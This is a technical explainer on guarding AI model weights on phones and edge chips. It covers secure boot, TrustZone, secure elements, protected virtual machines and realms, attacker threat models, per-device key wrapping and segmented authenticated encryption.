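# Hardware-backed keys and trusted execution for protecting AI models on phones and edge chips

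## How phones and small devices isolate keys and code

Phones, home devices and some microcontrollers now run neural networks on their own chips, so the user's data need not travel to a server. Each such device stores the model's weights, the learned numbers of the network, and anyone who copies them has the model. A company that ships a model this way gives the weights to every buyer, and some buyers will try to extract them. In *ASGARD* (2025), a design for shielding models on Android hardware, Moon, Kim and colleagues point out that the developer then loses valuable property and that the weights can leak information about the training data.

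The usual defence uses security hardware that most phones already contain for payments, fingerprint matching and copy-protected films. This hardware can hold a model's decryption key where the main operating system cannot read it. More ambitious designs also protect the memory in which the model runs.

### Three states of a model file

Ordinary encryption protects a model file well in the device's flash storage and in transit from the developer's server, but not while the model is running. A neural network multiplies its weights with the input, and the processor needs the weights decrypted to do this, because methods for computing on encrypted numbers are far too slow for a large network on a phone. The decrypted weights therefore sit in memory while the model runs, and a language model's weights take up a lot of it. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion weights, fills about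 8 GB at one byte per weight.

Once an app decrypts a model's weights into ordinary memory, anyone who controls the operating system can copy them. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), whose *TZ-LLM* system protects language models on phones, cite an earlier survey in which most mobile apps left their models completely unprotected. The others encrypted only the model file, so an attacker could wait for the app to decrypt it.

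Hiding the key inside the app does not help much, since the operating system can read the app too. The developer needs shielded places for the key and the multiplication, which can be on separate pieces of hardware.

### From a fused key to a running system

Phones and small devices isolate keys and code by relying on things that the factory puts into the chip and nobody can change afterwards. Arm's *Learn the architecture* (2020), a guide to the TrustZone security design in Arm processors, describes a small memory made of fuses, which the manufacturer can write only once. Among other things, it holds a random secret key that is different on every chip. Data encrypted with that key can be decrypted only on that chip, and an attacker who extracts the key from one phone can't use it to decrypt data on another.

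Since the A9 chip, the iPhone's security coprocessor has generated this key during manufacturing and written it to the fuses (Apple, 2026). The whole process runs inside the coprocessor, so neither Apple nor its suppliers can see or store the key. Software can use the hardware to encrypt or decrypt with the key but cannot read it. If someone moves the storage chip to another phone, the files on it stay unreadable.

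The fuses also often hold a hash, or short fingerprint, of the device maker's public key. The key isn't secret, so it can be stored in ordinary flash. If someone replaces the key, the replacement won't match the hash. The hash also takes up fewer of the expensive fuse bits than the whole key would.

Secure boot uses that public key to control what runs from the moment the power comes on:

1. The processor starts in the boot ROM, a small program that the chip maker builds into the silicon. No earlier code exists that could check it, so everything else has to take it on trust.
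2. The boot ROM loads the second-stage boot code from flash, checks the maker's signature on it, and starts it only if the signature is good.
3. The second stage sets up the main memory, then loads and checks the software for the secure part of the chip and the firmware that will start Android or another main operating system.
4. Each later stage checks the next one in the same way.

The boot ROM and the fused values are the root of trust, the hardware and first code that must be correct because everything else on the device relies on them. A component can be trusted only if every component that ran before it can be trusted.

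A signature check alone doesn't stop an attacker from reinstalling old firmware, because the old version's signature is still valid. If version 4 fixes a known flaw in version 3, an attacker could put version 3 back to exploit the flaw. Arm's remedy is a counter that can only go up. Each update raises it, and the device compares the firmware's version with the counter at boot. Attackers can also get around signatures through debugging ports, which let chip engineers inspect every part of the chip, including the secure parts. Manufacturers can permanently disable these ports by blowing further fuses before sale, or protect them with an authentication block if they want to debug returned devices.

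If the second-stage code fails its check, the phone usually cannot start. If the main operating system fails, the maker may let the phone boot anyway but withhold services that depend on the secure part, such as film playback. Access to a model key could be withheld in the same way.

Secure boot verifies the code that a device starts with, but it doesn't stop an attacker from later exploiting a flaw in the Linux kernel, even though every signature is still valid. To protect some code and data after such an attack, the chip has to isolate them from the compromised kernel.

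### Privilege levels and the secure monitor

Arm's designs dominate phones and small devices. An Arm application processor runs code at one of four privilege levels, which Arm calls exception levels and numbers EL0 to EL3:

- EL0 is for apps.
- EL1 is for the operating system's kernel.
- EL2 is for a hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines and decides what memory each of their kernels can see.
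- EL3 is for the secure monitor, the most privileged software on the chip.

Most of Android's code runs at EL0 and its Linux kernel runs at EL1, according to *AVF architecture*, Google's account of virtual machines on Android.

TrustZone adds a second division across these levels, between a normal world and a secure world. A processor core is in one world at a time, and each world has its own apps and kernel. Android runs in the normal world. The secure world runs a much smaller operating system and a few programs, called trusted applications, that do jobs such as key management. It is an example of a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the device where hardware prevents the main operating system from accessing the code and data inside. The secure world had no EL2 of its own until version 8.4 of the architecture added one as an option.

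One bit in a control register sets which world the core is in, and only software at EL3 can change it. When an Android app needs a trusted application to decrypt something, it calls a library, which writes the request into memory that both worlds can access and then calls a driver in the Linux kernel. The driver executes the secure monitor call, a special instruction that apps cannot use, and the core jumps to EL3. There the secure monitor saves the normal world's register contents, flips the bit, loads the secure world's registers and passes control to the secure kernel, which passes the request to the trusted application. The monitor has to save and restore the registers in software because the two worlds share one physical set of most of them.

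A request to a trusted application sits in normal-world memory, where any malicious program with enough privilege could alter it, so Arm tells developers of trusted applications to treat every request as possibly hostile. The normal world's scheduler also typically decides when the secure world runs. An attacker who controls Android can therefore deny a trusted application processor time, but cannot read its memory that way. This weakness is tolerable when protecting a model, since the phone's owner can always choose not to run the model.

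### How TrustZone divides memory and devices

The processor's state would do little to protect data if the memory system didn't enforce it. The processor therefore marks every access as secure or non-secure, and the mark travels with the access across the chip's internal wiring. Code in the normal world can only make non-secure accesses, while code in the secure world can make either kind. Arm suggests thinking of the mark as one more bit of the address. The same address with a different mark refers to a different location, in the caches as well as in memory, so a normal-world program that reads an address never gets a cached copy of the secure world's data.

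The check happens at the receiving end. A chip's designers can fix a simple peripheral, such as a timer, as secure or non-secure, or they can leave the choice to software that runs at boot, in which case the peripheral starts out secure. Wang and colleagues describe a unit called the TrustZone Protection Controller, which stops the normal world from operating any device marked secure.

A TrustZone Address Space Controller divides main memory into regions and marks each as belonging to the secure or normal world. Only secure-world software can change these marks. Arm's TZC-400 controller supports up to nine regions, though Wang and colleagues count eight usable ones. Each region must be a contiguous block of physical memory. Such blocks are hard to find once a phone has been running for a while, so device makers normally reserve the secure world's memory at boot and keep it small, typically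 10–32 MB according to Moon and colleagues.

Graphics processors and neural processing units (NPUs), which run neural networks quickly, use direct memory access (DMA) to fetch data without going through the main processor. Some of these blocks don't support TrustZone and send no mark, or always send the same one. The designer can then fix the mark in hardware or let secure software set it at boot. The most flexible option is to put an SMMU in front of the block to translate its addresses and limit what memory it can reach. Makers usually leave the NPU on the normal side because ordinary apps use it, so a model that moves into the secure world initially has no access to it.

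TrustZone isolates memory but does not itself encrypt it. Android cannot read weights in the secure world's part of main memory, but they are stored unencrypted in memory chips outside the processor. Arm warns that an attacker can read or change data there more easily than in on-chip memory. The secure world's on-chip memory is typically a couple of hundred kilobytes, which is enough for keys but far too small for a language model. Wang and colleagues exclude physical attacks on memory from their threat model for this reason.

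Chips with the hardware extension behind Arm's newer Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) are an exception. Arm's *Learn the architecture* (2022), in a volume on CCA, requires them to encrypt the secure world's memory as well. Whether a given phone encrypts this memory therefore depends on its chip, and cannot be determined from the word "TrustZone" on a data sheet.

### Four kinds of isolation

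Secure elements and security coprocessors isolate keys and code most completely because they are small, separate computers. Apple's Secure Enclave is the best-documented example; others include Google's Titan M2 and Samsung's Knox Vault. The Secure Enclave has its own processor, boot ROM and operating system. Apple says it uses a separate processor because many side-channel attacks, which read secrets from timing or similar traces, depend on malicious code running on the same core as its target.

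The Secure Enclave uses a region of the phone's ordinary memory, but a hardware engine encrypts everything stored there with a new random key at each start and attaches a tag that reveals tampering. Since the A11 chip, the engine also detects when an attacker restores an old copy of the data. Other circuits monitor the voltage and the clock and halt the Secure Enclave if either leaves its safe range, because a chip operating outside that range can skip a security check. Only software signed by Apple runs in the Secure Enclave, so an outside developer can have it create and use a key but cannot load a program or a language model into it.

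(Apple's newer "exclaves" sound similar and are something else. The Eclectic Light Company's *Do M4 chips have a new security processor?* found that they isolate code from the kernel but run it on the ordinary processor cores and the neural engine.)

TrustZone's secure world and Android take turns running on the main processor. The secure world has its own operating system, such as Qualcomm's TEE, Trustonic's Kinibi, Samsung's TEEGRIS or the open-source OP-TEE. A trusted application can run at the main processor's full speed, which no secure element can match.

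Outside developers have difficulty getting an application into the secure world. Linaro, an engineering organisation for Arm software, describes the secure world as a single domain with fixed boundaries, typically owned by the platform vendor. Its trusted applications come mostly from the chip maker and the device maker. Google's own secure-world system, Trusty, does not allow third-party trusted applications, according to Android's *Trusty TEE* documentation. A single party develops all the applications and packages them with the kernel in one signed image. Access is restricted because privileged secure-world software can read everything in the normal world, so each new program adds to the trusted computing base (TCB), all the hardware and software that must be free of exploitable flaws for the protection to hold. Even when a vendor is willing to accept outside applications, each TEE has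 its own way of deploying them, so a developer who wants to cover most Android phones has to support several.

Android's engineers built protected virtual machines in response to problems with the TrustZone TEE, which slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference's *Android Virtualization Framework* (2022) call "too privileged and fragmented to use". The slides list machine learning among the jobs that need to run elsewhere. A protected virtual machine runs beside Android, usually in the normal world, and a small hypervisor at EL2 keeps Android from reading its memory. Android's *Protected Virtual Machine Firmware* extends that guarantee to cases where an attacker has already taken over Android. Inside the virtual machine, developers get a Linux system with as much memory as the phone can spare, instead of a specialized system with little memory. Google's hypervisor is pKVM, but Qualcomm uses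 its own, Gunyah, on its chips.

pKVM protects only against software attacks. Moon and colleagues point out that it does not stop someone with physical access to the hardware, and that the secure world can still read everything, including the hypervisor. Apps need a restricted permission to use Android's programming interface for it. Android 15 made that permission available to all preinstalled apps, but apps that users install themselves still cannot get it.

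Arm's CCA runs protected virtual machines called realms, which the processor hardware isolates. It adds two worlds to TrustZone's normal and secure worlds: a realm world, and a root world for the monitor at EL3. Neither normal-world nor secure-world code can read a realm, so its owner no longer has to trust the phone maker's trusted applications, although the monitor can still read everything. CCA also requires realm memory to be encrypted, though Arm (2022) describes this as mainly a defence against reboot attacks, in which someone restarts the machine and reads what is left in memory.

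Arm intends the realms in its Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) for general developers who have no contract with the chip or device maker, and it lists protecting machine-learning models from theft as one use. A lack of hardware has been the obstacle; in early 2025, Moon and colleagues could find no real devices with CCA, which was their argument for building on ordinary virtual machines.

| Kind of isolation | Processor | Typical memory | Protection against physical attack | Open to outside developers? |
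|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure element or security coprocessor | Its own, small and slow | Small; meant for keys and short jobs | Strongest: in the Secure Enclave, encrypted memory plus voltage and clock monitors | No; apps can only ask it to use keys |
| TrustZone secure world | Main processor, in turns with Android | 10–32 MB, set aside at boot | None for main memory, unless the chip also supports CCA | Rarely; chip and device makers decide |
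| Protected virtual machine | Main processor, under a hypervisor | A limit set for each machine, out of main memory | None from pKVM | Preinstalled apps only, since Android 15 |
| Realm | Main processor, with hardware checks on every memory access | Taken from main memory on demand | Encrypted memory | Yes, by design |

The hardware that best resists physical probing has the least memory. Environments with enough memory for a language model are less resistant or, in the case of realms, may not be available on the phone. A developer can keep the model's key in a secure element and run the model in a virtual machine. This makes the key very hard to steal, but the decrypted weights are only as safe as the virtual machine.

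## Deciding which attacker the model must be kept from

Whether a virtual machine is safe enough for a model's weights depends on who wants them. No phone keeps everyone out, so a developer has to choose which attackers are worth stopping before choosing the hardware. Arm's white paper *Building a Secure System using TrustZone Technology* (2009) calls this "perhaps the most critical part of the design process", because a design that guards the wrong asset or overlooks a likely attack is easy to break. It recommends setting a minimum number of days and dollars that a given attack on a given asset should take. The defence works if the attack costs more than the thief can expect to gain.

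### A ladder of five attackers

The weakest attacker is another app on the same phone. Android's kernel gives every app its own memory and private files, so this attacker sees only what the model's app or the system shares, and no further protection is needed against it. This separation does not stop someone from downloading the model's app to a computer and unpacking it, so a model inside the app package needs encryption even if nobody ever attacks a phone.

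Malware that controls the kernel can read everything in the normal world, including decrypted weights, and can use a peripheral to copy memory by DMA. Kernel takeovers are realistic. *FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for running language models behind TrustZone, cites 40 million lines of code and 9,756 reported vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. The secure world, protected virtual machines and realms are all meant to stop this attacker.

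An owner who roots a phone takes the same control of the kernel on purpose. Unlocking the bootloader goes further, since the phone will then start a kernel that its maker never signed. The secure world can remain protected because the phone loads and checks it separately from Android. A protected virtual machine is more vulnerable. In ASGARD, the design by Moon and colleagues, the protecting hypervisor comes in the same image as Android's kernel, so an owner who could replace one could replace the other. ASGARD's virtual machine starts only on a phone whose bootloader is locked.

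The next attacker is an owner with equipment. Arm separates cheap hardware attacks, which need only tools from an electronics shop, from laboratory attacks. With cheap tools, an owner can try the debugging ports, monitor signals between chips or swap a memory chip. TrustZone leaves main memory unencrypted and therefore exposed to such attacks. Laboratory attackers can also use electron microscopes, probes on the silicon itself, lasers that disturb a running circuit, and measurements of power draw that can reveal keys. Arm puts laboratory attacks outside TrustZone's scope and suggests adding a smartcard chip for assets that need physical protection. Yiu (2023), in *An introduction to physical security for microcontroller devices*, likewise warns that TrustZone covers software and debugging attacks but not several physical ones. A secure element can protect the key at this level, and a realm's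 encrypted memory makes the memory chips less useful to a thief, but neither guarantees protection for a running language model against a well-equipped laboratory.

The most serious attacker is a group that finds a flaw in a whole chip family and publishes a way to exploit it. Arm calls this a class-break and gives games consoles and DVD copy protection as examples. The first break may take expensive microscope work, but repeating it costs almost nothing, and owners with no technical skill can follow the published instructions. The group can read whatever the flaw exposes on every phone with that chip. Once the isolation has failed, the developer can only wait for a patch and withhold the model from phones without it. If the flaw is in the boot ROM, no software update can rewrite the faulty code.

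Arm also warns about trusted employees, whom no phone hardware can stop. Bribing someone with access to design information is usually cheaper and faster than reverse-engineering a chip. Bribing someone with access to the weights on a developer's servers is probably also cheaper and faster than extracting them from a phone, so there is little benefit in protecting the weights much better on the phone than on the servers.

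### When the owner is the attacker

Phone makers built most of this hardware to keep the owner's secrets, such as fingerprints and payment keys, from thieves and malware. The owner has good reason to help by installing updates, leaving the bootloader locked and reporting a lost phone. When the hardware protects an AI model, however, the owner may be the person who wants to extract the model.

Android's security model allows an app developer, in principle, to stop a phone's owner from doing something on that phone. *The Android Platform Security Model (2023)*, a paper that first appeared in 2019, describes a rule that an action should happen only if every party involved consents to it. The parties include app developers and content producers as well as users, whereas more traditional operating systems mainly controlled what each user could access. Enforcing a developer's refusal is harder,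 because the owner has unlimited time, has the phone in hand and can choose which phone to attack.

The attacker's choice of phone probably matters most. A thief who wants a particular person's payment key must attack that person's phone before the victim blocks the account. A thief who wants a model can buy any phone the model runs on, including the oldest, keep it offline to avoid updates, and ruin a few for practice. The model is therefore only as safe as the weakest phone the developer supports. Arm's paper describes device owners as motivated but not technically competent, dependent on recipes that experts publish. That is surely true of most owners, but a single owner with the skill to extract the weights is enough for them to be copied.

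Malware, by contrast, is a roundabout way to steal a model that ships on every phone, since an attacker can just buy a phone. Kernel malware is a more serious threat to prompts and replies, which differ from person to person, and to models tuned on one user's data.

### What recent designs assume

Researchers apply little of this reasoning in their threat models. The table compares TZ-LLM, FlexServe, ASGARD and *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2025), which runs models inside realms on a simulated chip.

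| Work | Possible thief | What the thief controls | What must be free of exploitable flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| TZ-LLM, by Wang and colleagues | A curious user or a malicious app | All normal-world software, and even other trusted applications | The secure kernel, the model's trusted application, the NPU and its secure driver, the monitor |
| FlexServe, by Wu and colleagues | Someone who exploits a kernel flaw | The kernel, after a clean start | The secure world and a small added monitor |
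| ASGARD, by Moon and colleagues | A privileged attacker on the device | The normal world, apart from the small hypervisor and protected virtual machines | That hypervisor, the secure world, the software in the virtual machine |
| Realm study, by Abdollahi and colleagues | The client device, which may try to extract weights | The normal world, including its hypervisor | The monitor, the realm manager, the realm's software image |

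All four exclude physical attacks and side channels, although two of them name the user or the user's device as a possible thief. Wang and colleagues built TZ-LLM to stop proprietary models leaking to end users, yet they leave physical attacks on memory to future hardware. They argue that defences against side channels exist, and say they know of no public report of a side-channel attack stealing a language model's weights from a device. They also concede that TZ-LLM may add two side channels, because software in the normal world can see the size of each block of weights and the running time of each NPU job. They expect these to reveal the model's structure but not its weights.

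Moon and colleagues observe that most published side-channel attacks on models recover the structure or help train a lookalike, and that attacks on the raw weights tend to need physical access. This is reassuring if the attacker is malware, but the phone's owner has physical access from the start. Abdollahi and colleagues call physical and side-channel attacks significant threats and cite work on stealing weights from shielded networks, but exclude both kinds of attack from their scope. FlexServe's threat model assumes that the kernel is benign when the phone starts and that an attacker compromises it later, which may not be true if the owner has unlocked the bootloader.

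The argument for these exclusions is that software attacks spread easily. A working program can reach thousands of owners in a day at no cost, while a laboratory attack takes skilled people and expensive machines for each phone. GlobalPlatform, the industry body behind a standard set of security requirements for TEEs, likewise says its certification evaluation concentrates on flaws open to "widespread, software-based exploitation". Researchers working with TrustZone also cannot add memory encryption to a chip that lacks it, and blocking software attacks is worthwhile even if laboratory attacks remain possible.

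The objection is that model theft doesn't need to scale, because one laboratory attack on one phone yields the whole model, and copying the file afterwards is free. Wang and colleagues say that a model may cost millions of dollars to develop, and that sum could pay for a lot of laboratory time. Few thieves would hire a laboratory to steal a model barely better than one they can download for free. But for a model well ahead of the free ones, the objection seems right, and a developer should treat these four designs as protection against theft through software, not against every phone owner.

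### The chance of one leak in a fleet

Some simple arithmetic shows how demanding the goal is. Suppose that each of N phones gives up the weights with probability p during the model's commercial life, independently of the others. One phone holds out with probability 1 − p, and all of them hold out with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

which is close to 1 − e^(−Np) when p is small. If p is one in a million and N is one million, the chance is about 63%. With ten million phones it is above 99.9%. To get the risk for a million phones down to 1%, the developer would need p to be about one in a hundred million.

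However, it isn't realistic to assume that phones fail independently. Phones with the same chip share a boot ROM and often much of their secure-world software, so one flaw can open them all. In the extreme case, a chip family breaks all at once or not at all. Suppose a developer supports ten chip families, each with an illustrative 5% chance of a published break while the model is worth stealing. If the families fail independently, the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Supporting one more old chip family would raise that chance, but selling more phones with supported chips would not.

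If each phone has a fixed chance p of being broken, shared flaws make at least one leak less likely than independent flaws would, because phones tend to be broken together. But shared flaws also make a p of one in a million hard to believe, since a 5% chance of a break that affects a whole family of phones gives every phone in that family at least a 5% chance of being broken. However the breaks are related, the chance of a leak is at least as high as the chance for the weakest phone.

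Arm's usual remedy for expensive attacks is to give each device its own key, which works well when the key is what the attacker wants. Separate keys also stop one published key from unlocking every copy of a model. But the model's weights are the same on every phone, so a thief who decrypts one copy can publish the unencrypted file for anyone to use without a key.

### What a thief can learn by asking questions

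Even if the hardware isolates the model perfectly, the device's owner can still use it. The owner can therefore send it many inputs, record the outputs and train another network to imitate them, all without attacking the hardware. The imitation may be worse than the original.

Abdollahi and colleagues measured a related leak, membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether an example was in the model's training data. The attacker trains a stand-in model on similar data, then trains a classifier to recognise how a model behaves on examples it was trained on. The team ran the attack on two image networks, AlexNet and ResNet18, with three datasets and three amounts of attacker data. They compared an attacker who could inspect the whole model with one who saw only the predicted labels from a model running inside a realm.

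Isolation lowered the attacker's success rate by an average of 12.4 percentage points for AlexNet and 4.2 for ResNet18, but the results varied enough that these averages warrant some caution. In one AlexNet test the rate fell from 83.9% to 50%, no better than guessing, while in three of the eighteen comparisons the attacker did slightly or clearly better against the isolated model. Against the isolated ResNet18, the attacker was still right between 68.5% and 85.8% of the time. The experiment shows that labels alone can reveal a good deal about a model's training, though it did not test imitation.

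Developers can make the model's answers less informative or limit their number. ASGARD returns labels without the confidence scores that would show an imitator how close each decision was. This works better for a classifier than for a language model, which must return the text an imitator would train on. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest building an expiry date or a maximum number of uses into the realm's software, which would shut the realm down at that limit. The developer of an offline model cannot watch for suspicious accounts as a cloud provider can, and a limit low enough to stop a patient imitator might also cut off the heaviest honest users.

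## Binding a model's key to one device

Before a model can run in isolation, it has to reach the device and be stored there without anyone being able to read it. Developers can encrypt the model so that only a key inside that device's security hardware can decrypt it. If the owner copies the encrypted file to another phone, that phone can't decrypt it.

### From key pair to loaded model

1. When the app first starts, it asks the phone's security hardware to create a key pair. The private key is a hardware-backed key, which the app can ask to use but cannot read. The app sends the public key to the developer's server.
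2. The server checks that the public key came from genuine security hardware. This takes attestation, a signed statement from the device.
3. The developer has already encrypted the model once, with a random data key. Every device downloads the same encrypted file.
4. The server wraps the data key, which means encrypting it so that only this device's private key can recover it, and sends the result.
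5. Whenever the app loads the model, it gives the wrapped data key to the security hardware, which unwraps it. Other software then uses the data key to decrypt the weights.

Encrypting the model once with a shared key, then wrapping that key separately for each device, saves the server a lot of work. For a 4 GB model and a million devices, the server prepares one large file and a million wrapped keys of about 256 bytes each, or about 256 MB of keys in all. Encrypting the model separately for each device would produce 4 petabytes of files. Public-key encryption is also impractical for the whole model, because RSA-2048, a widely used method, can encrypt at most 190 bytes at a time with a common form of padding.

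The drawback is that every device shares one data key, so a thief who extracts it from one phone can publish those 32 bytes and let anyone decrypt their copy. Using a new data key for each release, or for each batch of customers, limits how many copies a leaked key can decrypt. The thief could publish the decrypted weights instead, but a short key is easier to spread than a 4 GB file and harder to take down.

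With elliptic curves, another public-key method, the server and the device each compute the same wrapping key without sending it. The device has a secret number d and publishes D = dG, where G is a fixed point on the curve. Nobody knows a practical way to work out d from D on an ordinary computer. The server picks a one-time secret e, sends E = eG, and computes eD. The device's security hardware computes dE, the only step that needs d. Both results are the same point, deG, which each side hashes into the wrapping key.

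### Checking a large file piece by piece

Authenticated encryption adds a tag, a short value calculated from the key and the data, which lets the device detect any change to the file. The device shouldn't use decrypted data before it has checked the tag. If a 4 GB file had a single tag, the device would have to read the entire file before it could safely use the first layer of the network.

Developers therefore split the file into segments, each with its own tag. Separate tags aren't enough on their own, because an attacker could drop or reorder segments and every remaining tag would still be valid. Fábrega, Len and colleagues, in *Random-Access AEAD for Fast Lightweight Online Encryption*, describe a simple remedy called STREAM, which comes from Hoang, Reyhanitabar and colleagues (2018), in *Online Authenticated-Encryption and its Nonce-Reuse Misuse-Resistance*. Every authenticated encryption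 takes a nonce, a value that must never repeat under the same key. STREAM builds the nonce for each segment from three parts:

(N, i, b)

Here N is fixed for the whole file, i is the segment's number, and b is 1 for the last segment and 0 for the others. If an attacker moves segment 7 to position 8, the device decrypts it with the wrong i and the tag check fails. If the attacker cuts off the end of the file, the check also fails, because the new last segment was encrypted with b = 0 and the device decrypts it with b = 1.

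Google's encryption library, Tink, uses a related design. *Streaming Authenticated Encryption with Associated Data (Streaming AEAD)* recommends 1 MB segments for most uses, which let a device decrypt with about 1 MB of working memory. A 4 GB model is split into 3,815 segments, and their 16-byte tags add about 61 KB. Tink also offers 4 KB segments for devices with little memory, but the tags would then add almost 16 MB.

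A device can decrypt the segments in any order, so it can load one layer at a time or split the work among several processor cores. A loader that reads segments out of order may miss a truncated file unless it checks the last segment. Changing one segment means encrypting the whole file again, so a developer who expects to update part of a model often should put that part in a separate file. Developers with government customers may need a different scheme, because neither STREAM nor Tink complies with the US FIPS 140-3 rules for choosing nonces. Fábrega and colleagues designed the FLOE scheme to meet those rules.

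### Keeping out an older model

Authentication tags do not stop someone from reinstalling an older version of the model, just as signatures alone do not prevent a return to old firmware. A device's owner might prefer an older version because it has fewer restrictions.

The first step is to include the model's name and version number as associated data, which the authentication tag covers but the encryption leaves readable. Nobody can then relabel version 3 as version 4. However, the owner can still restore the complete old package, with its old label and wrapped key. To prevent this, the device needs to store the lowest version it should accept in a counter like the one secure boot uses.

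An app without access to such a counter can create a new key pair for each release and delete the old one. However, Android stores keys as encrypted files, so an attacker with full control might save a copy of the old key file and restore it later, unless the hardware supports rollback protection for keys. The developer can also have the app request a current wrapped key from the server at every start, but then the app can't be used offline.

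### Android's two places for a key

An Android app creates its key through Keystore. By default, a trusted application in the TEE holds the key. The app can instead request StrongBox, which keeps the key in a secure element.

Requiring Android StrongBox would exclude many customers. *KeyDroid* (Blessing, Anderson and Beresford, 2025), a study of key storage in Android apps, cites an estimate that 45% of Android devices had a secure element in 2023, compared with 96% of iPhones. Android can also fall back to a software key if the hardware doesn't support what the app requested. An app can check where its key is stored, but the result may be false on a rooted phone, so the server needs attestation.

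| | Android Keystore in the TEE | Android StrongBox | Apple's Secure Enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to wrap a data key | RSA up to 4,096 bits; elliptic curves since Android 12 | RSA-2048; the P-256 elliptic curve | P-256; ML-KEM-768 and ML-KEM-1024 |
| Can apps use AES keys inside it? | Yes, 128 or 256 bits | Yes, 128 or 256 bits | No |
| Can a server send it a key to keep? | Yes, since Android 9 | Yes, since Android 9 | No, it must create its own |

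Apps set the conditions for using a key when they create it and cannot change those conditions afterwards. Google's *Android Keystore system* lists limits on the key's purpose and algorithm, the dates when it is valid, and how recently the user must have unlocked the phone or scanned a fingerprint. Android 12 added support for keys that can be used only a limited number of times.

Several of these conditions do little to protect a model. A fingerprint check stops someone who has stolen the phone, but an owner who wants the weights can supply the fingerprint. Expiry dates would suit a rented model, but Google warns that the secure hardware usually cannot enforce them because it has no trustworthy clock of its own. Android's ordinary software enforces them instead, so an attacker who controls that software can get around them.

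Android automatically applies two protections that are more useful against an owner. Keystore ties each key to the public key that verified the operating system at boot and to the bootloader's lock state. According to Google's documentation for phone makers, if the owner unlocks the bootloader or installs a system signed by someone else, existing keys stop working until the owner restores the original state. Since Android 7, Keystore has also tied keys to the system's version and security patch level, so an owner who goes back to an older, vulnerable release can't use keys from the newer one. The owner of an unlocked phone can still create a new key pair, so the server must refuse to wrap a data key for that pair.

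### Apple's Secure Enclave and keychain

On an iPhone, the app must have the Secure Enclave create the key pair, because plain keys can't be moved in or out of the enclave. Apple's *Protecting keys with the Secure Enclave* calls this restriction "fundamental to its security". A server can still wrap a data key with the enclave's public key, using the elliptic-curve method above and AES-GCM, a common form of authenticated encryption. The app then receives the unwrapped data key, while the private key stays in the enclave.

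That article gives P-256 as the only supported key type, but Apple's *SecureEnclave* reference page also lists ML-KEM, a newer method designed to withstand quantum computers. This is probably a minor benefit for most models, since their weights may be worthless by the time a quantum computer could unwrap an old key.

An app sets the conditions for using a key through the keychain, Apple's store for passwords and keys. It can make the key available only while the phone is unlocked or, for a model that works in the background, at any time after the first unlock since a restart. It can also require a face or fingerprint, or require that nobody has enrolled a new one since the key was made. The Secure Enclave evaluates these rules itself. An item marked "this device only" won't work on a new phone restored from a backup, so the app must create a new key pair there and request a new wrapped data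 key.

A phone keeps its Secure Enclave private keys outside the enclave in wrapped form, and only the enclave that issued a key can unwrap it, according to an Apple support engineer who signs as Quinn in *Secure Enclave Cryptokit*, a discussion on Apple's developer site. Quinn first believed that such a key was also tied to the app that created it. After another developer reported otherwise, Quinn passed a key between two apps on iOS 26.4.2, and the second app could use it. An app that saves its wrapped private key in an ordinary file therefore relies on that file staying private. Storing the key in the keychain is safer because the keychain controls which apps can reach it.

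### Decrypting a 4 GB model

Sending the whole model through the secure element would keep the data key inside it, but Blessing and colleagues timed AES-GCM on a Pixel 8 phone and found this far too slow. The table extends their final measurements to a model of 4 billion bytes (about 3,815 MiB). They measured encryption, but decryption with AES-GCM takes about the same amount of work.

| Where AES runs on the Pixel 8 | Time for 1 MiB | Estimate for 4 GB |
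|---|---|---|
| Software on the main processor | 0.02 seconds | A little over a minute |
| Android Keystore in the TEE | 0.42 seconds | 27 minutes |
| Android StrongBox | 15.43 seconds | 16 hours |

An earlier version of the study reported about 3 seconds per MiB for Android StrongBox, but even at that speed the whole model would take more than three hours. Samsung's Galaxy S24 was faster than the Pixel in the TEE, at 0.06 seconds per MiB, but slower in StrongBox, at 26.39 seconds per MiB. The whole model would take the S24 about four minutes in the TEE and 28 hours in StrongBox.

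The secure element should therefore unwrap only the 32-byte data key. On the Pixel 8, signing a message of about 10 KB in Android StrongBox took 0.15 seconds. Unwrapping with an elliptic-curve key needs a similar private-key calculation, so it should also take well under a second. Creating an RSA-2048 key pair took over nine seconds, but the app does this only once.

The main processor then decrypts the 3,815 segments. A minute would still be a long wait at every start, but the test used Android's Java interface. Native code that uses the processor's built-in AES instructions should cut the time to seconds.

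The TEE runs on the same main processor as ordinary software but takes longer. Much of the difference is probably because each Keystore request has to go from the app through a system service to the trusted application and back. A trusted application that decrypts the model in bulk could avoid most of those trips, but outside developers can rarely install one on a phone.

### Where the data key and the weights end up

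In the simplest design, the security hardware returns the data key to the app, which decrypts the model into its own memory. The app can erase the key after decryption, but the kernel can still read the weights for as long as the model runs. Android StrongBox adds little protection here, because an attacker who can read the app's memory doesn't need to break into the secure element.

Android can keep the data key out of the app's memory. The server wraps the key in a special format, and the security hardware imports it as a hardware-backed key without revealing it to Android. The hardware must then decrypt every segment. At the Pixel 8's TEE speed, this would take less than half a second for a 1 MiB model but 27 minutes for a 4 GB one, as shown in the table. The decrypted weights still go back to the app, where they are exposed.

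Apple's hardware decrypts in bulk without this delay. An encryption engine between the iPhone's flash storage and main memory decrypts files as the phone reads them. Apple says the engine never exposes the unwrapped file key to software. The decrypted file still ends up in ordinary memory.

Some edge devices use a half-measure in which the TEE decrypts the model but a normal-world program runs it. Thistle, which sells security software for such devices, describes a version built on OP-TEE:

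1. A loader passes the encrypted model to a trusted application, which has the data key in secure storage.
2. The trusted application decrypts the model and writes the plain weights to a buffer in the Linux kernel's memory.
3. A kernel module checks the signature of any program that asks for the buffer, and gives approved programs read-only access.
4. The inference program reads the weights as if they were an ordinary file.

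The loader never has access to the unencrypted weights, and an unapproved program can't simply open the buffer. But the weights are in the normal world, so their secrecy depends on the kernel. Thistle says that a privileged attacker can bypass the signature check unless the device also uses secure boot, accepts only signed kernel modules, blocks debuggers from attaching to programs, verifies its system files and restricts what even an administrator can do to the kernel. Even then, an attacker who exploits a kernel flaw can read the buffer. Thistle's diagram also shows AES in CTR mode, which has no authentication tag. If someone flips a bit in the encrypted file, the same bit flips in the decrypted weights, and the device can't detect the change without a separate check.

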